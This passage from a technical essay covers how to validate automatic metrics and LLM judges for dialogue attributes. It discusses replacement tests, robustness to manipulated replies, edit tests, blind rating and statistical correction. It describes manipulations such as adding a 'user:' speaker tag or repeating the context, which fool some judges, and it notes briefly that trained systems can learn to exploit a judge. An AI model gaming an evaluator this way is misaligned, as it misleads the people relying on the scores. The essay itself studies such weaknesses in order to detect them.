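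The allowance is 10 percentage points when the model replaces crowdworkers and 20 when it replaces experts, because the model costs less than they do. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than they are.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, one of which rates the emotional support that chatbots give to queer teenagers on ten aspects. On that dataset, all six models passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed for each of five other aspects, and none passed for the remaining four. A model that passes for one attribute therefore can't be assumed to pass for another, even on the same replies.

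This test needs the same annotators to rate many of the same items, which crowdsourced studies often can't arrange. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the test rules out a larger fall in alpha at the 5% level.

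They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when a model needed to pass with only one of up to five prompting methods, though trying several methods on the same items also gives a poor model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

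Models could fail the test even when human raters agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one human rating with a model's lowered it to 0.61 or lower. Very low human agreement makes the test too easy, because the allowance grows with disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha was below about 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Above 0.2, around 100 items are often enough.

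Both tests could also assess a metric such as MAE, but its scores would first have to be converted to the raters' scale, using replies not included in the test. The raters' individual scores are also needed, not just their averages.

A pass supports replacing only one rater. Averaging the ratings of five people raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.88 because they make partly different mistakes, but five runs of the same model mostly repeat the same ones. In the entailment experiment by Elangovan and colleagues, repeated labels from Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.96, although the model often disagreed with people. Replacing the whole panel with one model therefore loses the benefit of averaging, even if the model is as good as any single member.

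A metric that can't replace human raters may still reduce the number of ratings needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a study of machine translation metrics, evaluates metrics by how many ratings they save. If an evaluator combines a metric's scores with a sample of human ratings, as in the PPI++ method, the metric can save at most about $r^2$ of the ratings needed for the same precision, where $r$ is the correlation between scores and ratings within the evaluated system's replies. A correlation of 0.58 would save at most about a third of the ratings. ADEM's pooled correlation of 0.44 suggests a saving of up to 19%, but its average correlation within an unfamiliar source was 0.13, which would save less than 2%.

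## Tests that a score measures the attribute

A score can correlate with ratings of an attribute without measuring that attribute. Suppose 50 of 100 replies are happy, and 40 of the happy replies and 10 of the others contain an exclamation mark. A program that only checked for exclamation marks would have a correlation of 0.60 with perfectly accurate ratings of happiness, slightly above MAE's 0.58 for persona. But it would give full marks for happiness to any reply with an exclamation mark, including "I'm sorry for your loss!"

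A score is a valid measure of an attribute if it rises and falls with the attribute and with little else. Correlation with human ratings is weak evidence of this. If the attribute is happiness, for example, the happier replies in an ordinary sample may also be longer, be more fluent or contain more words like "great", and a score that tracks any of these properties will correlate with happiness. To find out which property affects the score, an evaluator has to change one and keep the others the same. Some properties are hard to separate from the attribute. A question mark, for example, helps make an utterance a question. The useful test is whether the score changes when readers see no change in the attribute.

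High correlations on many qualities at once can also be ambiguous. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations between human and LLM ratings, with no clear distinction between evaluation categories, and concluded that LLM judges reliably approximate human judgement. The same pattern would appear if people and LLM judges both rated every quality by their overall impression of the reply. A simple check is to also correlate the judge's persona scores with people's fluency ratings. If that correlation is as high as the one with people's persona ratings, the study can't show that the judge measures persona.

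### Four kinds of manipulated reply

*Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether metrics prefer a damaged or irrelevant reply to a human-written one. It used 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, a dataset in which people converse using supplied facts. For each conversation, a script produced about 20 manipulated replies of four kinds. In one conversation, someone asks "What did you want to drink?" and the human-written reply is "I was thinking about getting a soda."

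| Manipulation | Example |
|---|---|
| Speaker tag | "user: I was thinking about getting a soda." |
| Fixed reply | "fantastic! how are you?" |
| Ungrammatical reply | "a I soda was about thinking getting ." |
| Repeated context | "What did you want to drink?" |

The comparison covered three metrics. DialogRPT is a set of models trained on Reddit data, including upvotes and the length of discussions. UniEval is a version of T5 that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply. PromptEval has a large language model rate the reply from 1 to 5. Its "direct" version uses the rating the model writes, and its "weighted" version averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

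DialogRPT's overall score had a Kendall correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings on DailyDialog, so Vasselli and colleagues left it out of the manipulation tests, even though the idea for the speaker tags came from an earlier finding that adding "teacher:" to a reply raised DialogRPT's scores. The table shows the main DailyDialog results for the other two metrics. The last five columns give the percentage of cases where the manipulation succeeded.

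| | Correlation with people | Speaker tag | Fixed | Ungrammatical | Repeated context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 76 | 23 |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.51 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 43 | 23 |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.49 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 35 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.51 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 39 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.56 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
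| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Vasselli and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and resistance to manipulation do not always go together. The Spearman correlation between them is about 0.54 over the nine versions tested (the table omits two that used Llama 2). But for all four language models, the direct version agreed better with people and was easier to fool. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this partly to ties. The direct version often gave both replies the same whole number, and ties appear to count as successes for the manipulation.

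Two releases of GPT-4 differed even more, although with direct scoring both had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings. Adding "user:" to the reply succeeded 39% of the time with GPT-4o and 86% of the time with an earlier preview.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The raters also judged general quality, and an attribute metric should treat some of the manipulated replies differently. "Fantastic! how are you?" is happy and asks a question, so it meets the request in the running example, though it is an odd answer to a question about drinks. Adding a speaker tag changes neither attribute, so an attribute metric should score the replies with and without the tag equally, even though such a tie counts against a quality metric. Anyone who reuses these manipulations to test attribute metrics has to decide the correct result for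 each case first, and needs a separate check on whether the reply makes sense in context.

### Broken text

*The Illusion of Control* documents a case in which classifiers scored nearly unreadable text above chance. It examines a steering method that, when it fails, can produce little more than the words "class" and "kids" repeated. The requests were for restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine, tense and gender of writer. In one test, every request was for the same new combination, a negative present-tense review of an American restaurant by a man. The classifiers gave the broken text an average accuracy of 64%, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. On the 39 combinations from training, the average was 41%.

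This happens because the classifiers tend to label garbled text as "negative", "male", "present" and a cuisine other than American. Three of these four defaults matched the request. If the classifiers always gave these labels, accuracy would be measured as 75% for a system that had written nothing meaningful. The same could happen with DailyDialog, where most of the emotion labels are "happiness". If a classifier labels garbled replies as happy and most of the test requests are for happiness, a broken system will score well.

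As a separate check, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 20 broken texts that the method had produced with a smaller language model for attribute combinations seen in training. It gave one point each for the requested sentiment, cuisine and tense. The texts averaged 0.80 points out of 3, below the roughly 1.2 expected from guessing. The classifiers' accuracy on the full set of broken texts was 43%, or about chance. A classifier has to choose a cuisine even when the text mentions no food, whereas the judge can decide that no cuisine is present. The sample was small and nobody compared the judge's marks with human ones, but giving no credit for an absent attribute is clearly better.

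In a second example from the paper, where the request specified only sentiment, one classifier scored the failed method at 50% and another at 92%. The broken texts probably contained some signs of the requested sentiment that only the second classifier recognised. The paper instead attributes the 92% to that classifier's tendency to label broken text "positive". But the classifier found the requested sentiment in 83% of the texts that were supposed to be negative, and a classifier that always answered "positive" would have found it in none of them.

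Metric designers can choose whether to count signs of an attribute in repetitive or ungrammatical text. *Steering Without Breaking* counts them. It instructed its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label such text whenever the attribute was still recognisable, so "match match match" counts as sports. The judge could answer "none" only if there was nothing to interpret. Fluency had a separate score from 1 to 5.

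Keeping the two scores separate is informative only if the fluency score affects the result. With one steering method, a model called DREAM reached 100% classifier confidence for sports while its average fluency was 1.00, the score for gibberish. This setting was still selected as the method's best because another measure of text quality was within its limit.

For dialogue, the stricter rule is better for the main result, because a single word can convey a topic or a sentiment but not a speech act or a fact about the speaker. For example, "where where where" isn't a question, and a reader wouldn't learn from "skate skate skate" that the speaker likes skating.

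The lenient rule is still useful for diagnosing errors. Suppose that 60 of a system's 100 replies are sensible and happy, 15 are sensible but not happy, and 25 are garbled strings of happy words. The lenient rule gives 85% and the strict rule 60%. A developer would want both figures, because the garbled replies need weaker steering and the 15 that are not happy need stronger steering.

### Swapping the request

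The cheapest test of an attribute metric needs no human ratings. The evaluator keeps the context and reply the same, changes the request given to the metric, and checks that the score falls. In a test of control, by contrast, the system writes a new reply for each request.

For example, the reply "Wow, congratulations! When was it?" might score 0.9 when the request is for happiness. If the same reply scores 0.2 when the request is for sadness, the metric passes the test. If it scores 0.8, the metric is probably measuring the reply's overall quality. The evaluator can repeat this for 100 replies and count how often the score falls.

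The replacement request has to be chosen carefully. Sadness is easy to distinguish from happiness, but surprise is hard to distinguish from it when the reply begins with "Wow". For reply D, "I was out on the ice all morning", the score should fall when the persona "I have two dogs" replaces "I like to skate". It shouldn't fall much when the replacement is "I enjoy ice fishing", because the reply fits that persona just as well.

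A metric that ignores the request will fail this test, but one that simply matches words can pass it.

### Editing one attribute

In the next test, the evaluator keeps the request the same and edits the reply. Some edits remove one attribute and leave the other, and some should affect neither.

| Version of reply A | Happiness score | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| "Wow, congratulations! You earned it." | should stay the same | should fall |
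| "Oh. When was it?" | should fall | should stay the same |
| "Wow, congratulations! When was it, if you don't mind my asking?" | should stay the same | should stay the same |
| "user: Wow, congratulations! When was it?" | should stay the same | should stay the same |

Suppose the original reply scores 0.9 for happiness. The score falls to 0.3 when an edit removes the happiness, as it should, but it also falls to 0.5 when an edit removes only the question. The unwanted drop is two thirds as large as the wanted one. A developer who used this score to make replies happier would end up with a system that asks more questions.

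It is hard to change only one thing about a reply. Some readers may find "You earned it" warmer than the question it replaces, in which case a higher happiness score would be correct. Two or three people should therefore compare the versions without seeing the metric's scores, and the evaluator should drop any pair in which these people think the wrong attribute changed.

### Attribute words without the attribute

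A metric that counts attribute words can pass both of the previous tests, because replies and edits that remove an attribute usually remove its typical words too. Detecting such a metric requires replies that express the attribute without those words, or use the words without expressing the attribute.

| Request | Reply | Attribute present? |
|---|---|---|
| happiness | "Oh great, one more terrible driver on the road. Congratulations." | no, because it is sarcastic |
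| happiness | "I can't say I'm happy or excited about that." | no, because it is a denial |
| "I like to skate" | "My brother wrote 'I like to skate' on my profile, but I've never tried it." | no, although it copies the whole sentence |
| "I like to skate" | "I was out on the ice all morning." | yes, to most readers |

The last row is necessary because a metric could get the first three right by giving everything a low score. P-SIM would probably fail on the third row because the reply contains "skate". If it removes "never" as a common word, the denial is lost before the comparison.

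A reply that only copies a persona sentence expresses the requested fact, so an attribute metric should give it a high score even when it doesn't fit the conversation. A separate check of whether the reply makes sense should detect the poor fit.

Results for each kind of case should appear separately, because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on one kind. If 20 of 200 test replies are sarcastic and the metric gets only those 20 wrong, its overall accuracy is still 90%.

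### New values, systems and datasets

Developers choose prompts, templates and thresholds that work on their development data, so a fair test needs data that they didn't use to make those choices. For example, they could develop an emotion metric on five emotions and test it on a sixth, such as fear. They should also hold out at least one dialogue system, since ADEM's scores correlated much less with human ratings on systems that it had not been trained on.

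UniEval shows why a metric should be tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Its developers trained it on data made from Topical-Chat, and on that dataset its scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.49 with the overall ratings that Vasselli and colleagues used. Repeating the last utterance or a supplied fact fooled it only 4% of the time. On DailyDialog, the correlation was 0.35 and repeated context fooled it 76% of the time. The training data may not be the only reason for the difference. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat's longer replies make repetition easier to detect, and they had to reword some of UniEval's questions for DailyDialog because it has no supplied facts.

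Testing a single new value is not enough, because a classifier's default label may happen to match it. In the restaurant reviews, the failed steering method scored 64% on a single new combination. When *The Illusion of Control* left out half of the 40 combinations, the same language model scored 51%.

### Blind ratings

Raters in a validation study should not know which system wrote a reply or how the metric scored it. An evaluator can shuffle the systems' replies and remove clues such as speaker names.

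In *Steering Without Breaking*, two of the authors read 100 texts with the judge's labels visible and marked whether they agreed with each label. After resolving their disagreements, they accepted 99% of the sentiment labels, 97% of the topic labels and 89% of the formality labels. These figures are probably too high, because raters who are unsure can easily accept the label they see. For example, if raters find 80% of texts clear, agree with the judge on all of those, and accept the judge's label for the other 20%, agreement is 100%. If they had to choose between two labels without seeing the judge's, and guessed on the unclear texts, agreement would be about 90%.

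The average for formality also combines two very different results. The authors accepted 99% of the judge's "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. The judge was therefore less reliable on informality, which was the requested style for two of the study's four language models.

### Correcting the average with a small rated sample

Even a valid metric makes mistakes, so the last step is to correct its average for the system under test. Suppose the system has written 1,000 replies that were supposed to express happiness. An automatic judge labels all of them, and people rate 100 chosen at random.

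| | People: happy | People: not happy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: happy | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge: not happy | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The judge labels 594 of the other 900 replies as happy, which makes 664 out of 1,000. People agreed with 54 of the judge's 70 "happy" labels and found 6 happy replies among the 30 that it had rejected. Applying these rates to all 1,000 replies gives

$$\theta \approx 0.664 \times \frac{54}{70} + 0.336 \times \frac{6}{30} \approx 0.58.$$

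The estimate would be 66% from the judge alone and 60% from the human-labelled sample alone. The combined estimate is slightly below 60% because the judge classified a smaller share of replies as happy among the 900 than in the sample, which suggests that the sample contained a few too many happy replies by chance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no labels this calculation is equivalent to PPI++ with the best choice of its weight $\lambda$. With $m$ rated and $n$ unrated replies, that weight is

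$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\left(\frac{54}{70} - \frac{6}{30}\right) = 0.9 \times 0.57 \approx 0.51,$$

and PPI++ gives $0.60 + 0.51 \times (0.66 - 0.70) \approx 0.58$ as before. They also prove that no other standard estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. From their formula, the variance is that of the human sample alone multiplied by

$$1 - r^2 \, \frac{n}{n+m},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Here $r$ is 0.53, so the 95% margin of error falls from about 9.6 points to 8.3. That is the same improvement as having people rate another 35 replies.

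The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, does much worse on the same data, giving 52% with a margin of error of about 18 points. It does worse because it uses the rated sample only to estimate error rates, without taking into account how many of those replies people found happy.

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference with real ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They had between 414 and 494 human choices for each of three pairs of models, and two judge models also chose between the same answers. They then estimated the win rate 1,000 times, each time treating only a random 10% of the human choices as known. Without correction, some of the judges' 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with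 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

However, Chen and colleagues did not include the simplest alternative, using the human choices alone. With 41 to 49 human choices, an ordinary 90% interval would be only about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have saved no human work in this test. The judges were poor, with a Youden's $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The correction removed their bias but could not add information that was missing from their judgements.

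For ratings on a scale, the evaluator can replace the two rates with the average human rating for each score the judge gives. Other recent methods start from different assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, meant for small samples.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most such methods assume the evaluator chooses the rated items by a fixed scheme. If an evaluator saved money by having people rate only the replies on which two judges disagree, the error rates would be wrong for the full set, because the judges probably make more mistakes on those replies than on the rest. The evaluator could instead sample both groups at known rates, perhaps half of the disagreements and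 a twentieth of the agreements, and weight each rating to correct for the difference.

### The cost of validation

These tests can require as many human ratings as the evaluation that the metric is supposed to replace. Suppose a validation study for one attribute uses 100 edited replies, 100 replies with misleading words and 100 ordinary replies, and five people rate each reply. That makes 1,500 ratings. Comparing five systems on 100 replies each, with three raters per reply, also takes 1,500 ratings. For a single comparison, it would be simpler to use human ratings without the metric.

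The usual argument for validating a metric is that developers need to do it only once per attribute and can then use the metric for years. They do need to validate it for each attribute, because the validity of LLM judges varies between tasks and properties, as *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) notes. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated at only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings of intentionality and style, even after extensive prompt work. The study used 50 samples from DailyDialog, so the true correlations could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57, but it used two other qualities for training.

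Validating a judge against human judgement once may not be enough. A new version of the judge can behave differently, as the two releases of GPT-4 did with speaker tags. The same judge's error rates can also change when it scores new dialogue systems. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini had a $J$ of 0.43 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.14 when comparing it with Qwen3, although each figure comes from fewer than 50 human choices. Training a system on the judge's scores is even riskier, because the system can learn to exploit the judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* gives examples of this from its own models.

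The edited replies and the replies with misleading words keep their human labels, so they can be reused to test a new judge. A new system still needs its own rated sample. With five raters for each of 100 replies, that takes 500 ratings, a third of the original cost. A developer who tries thirty versions of a system could use the automatic score to narrow them down and pay for human ratings only on the last two or three.
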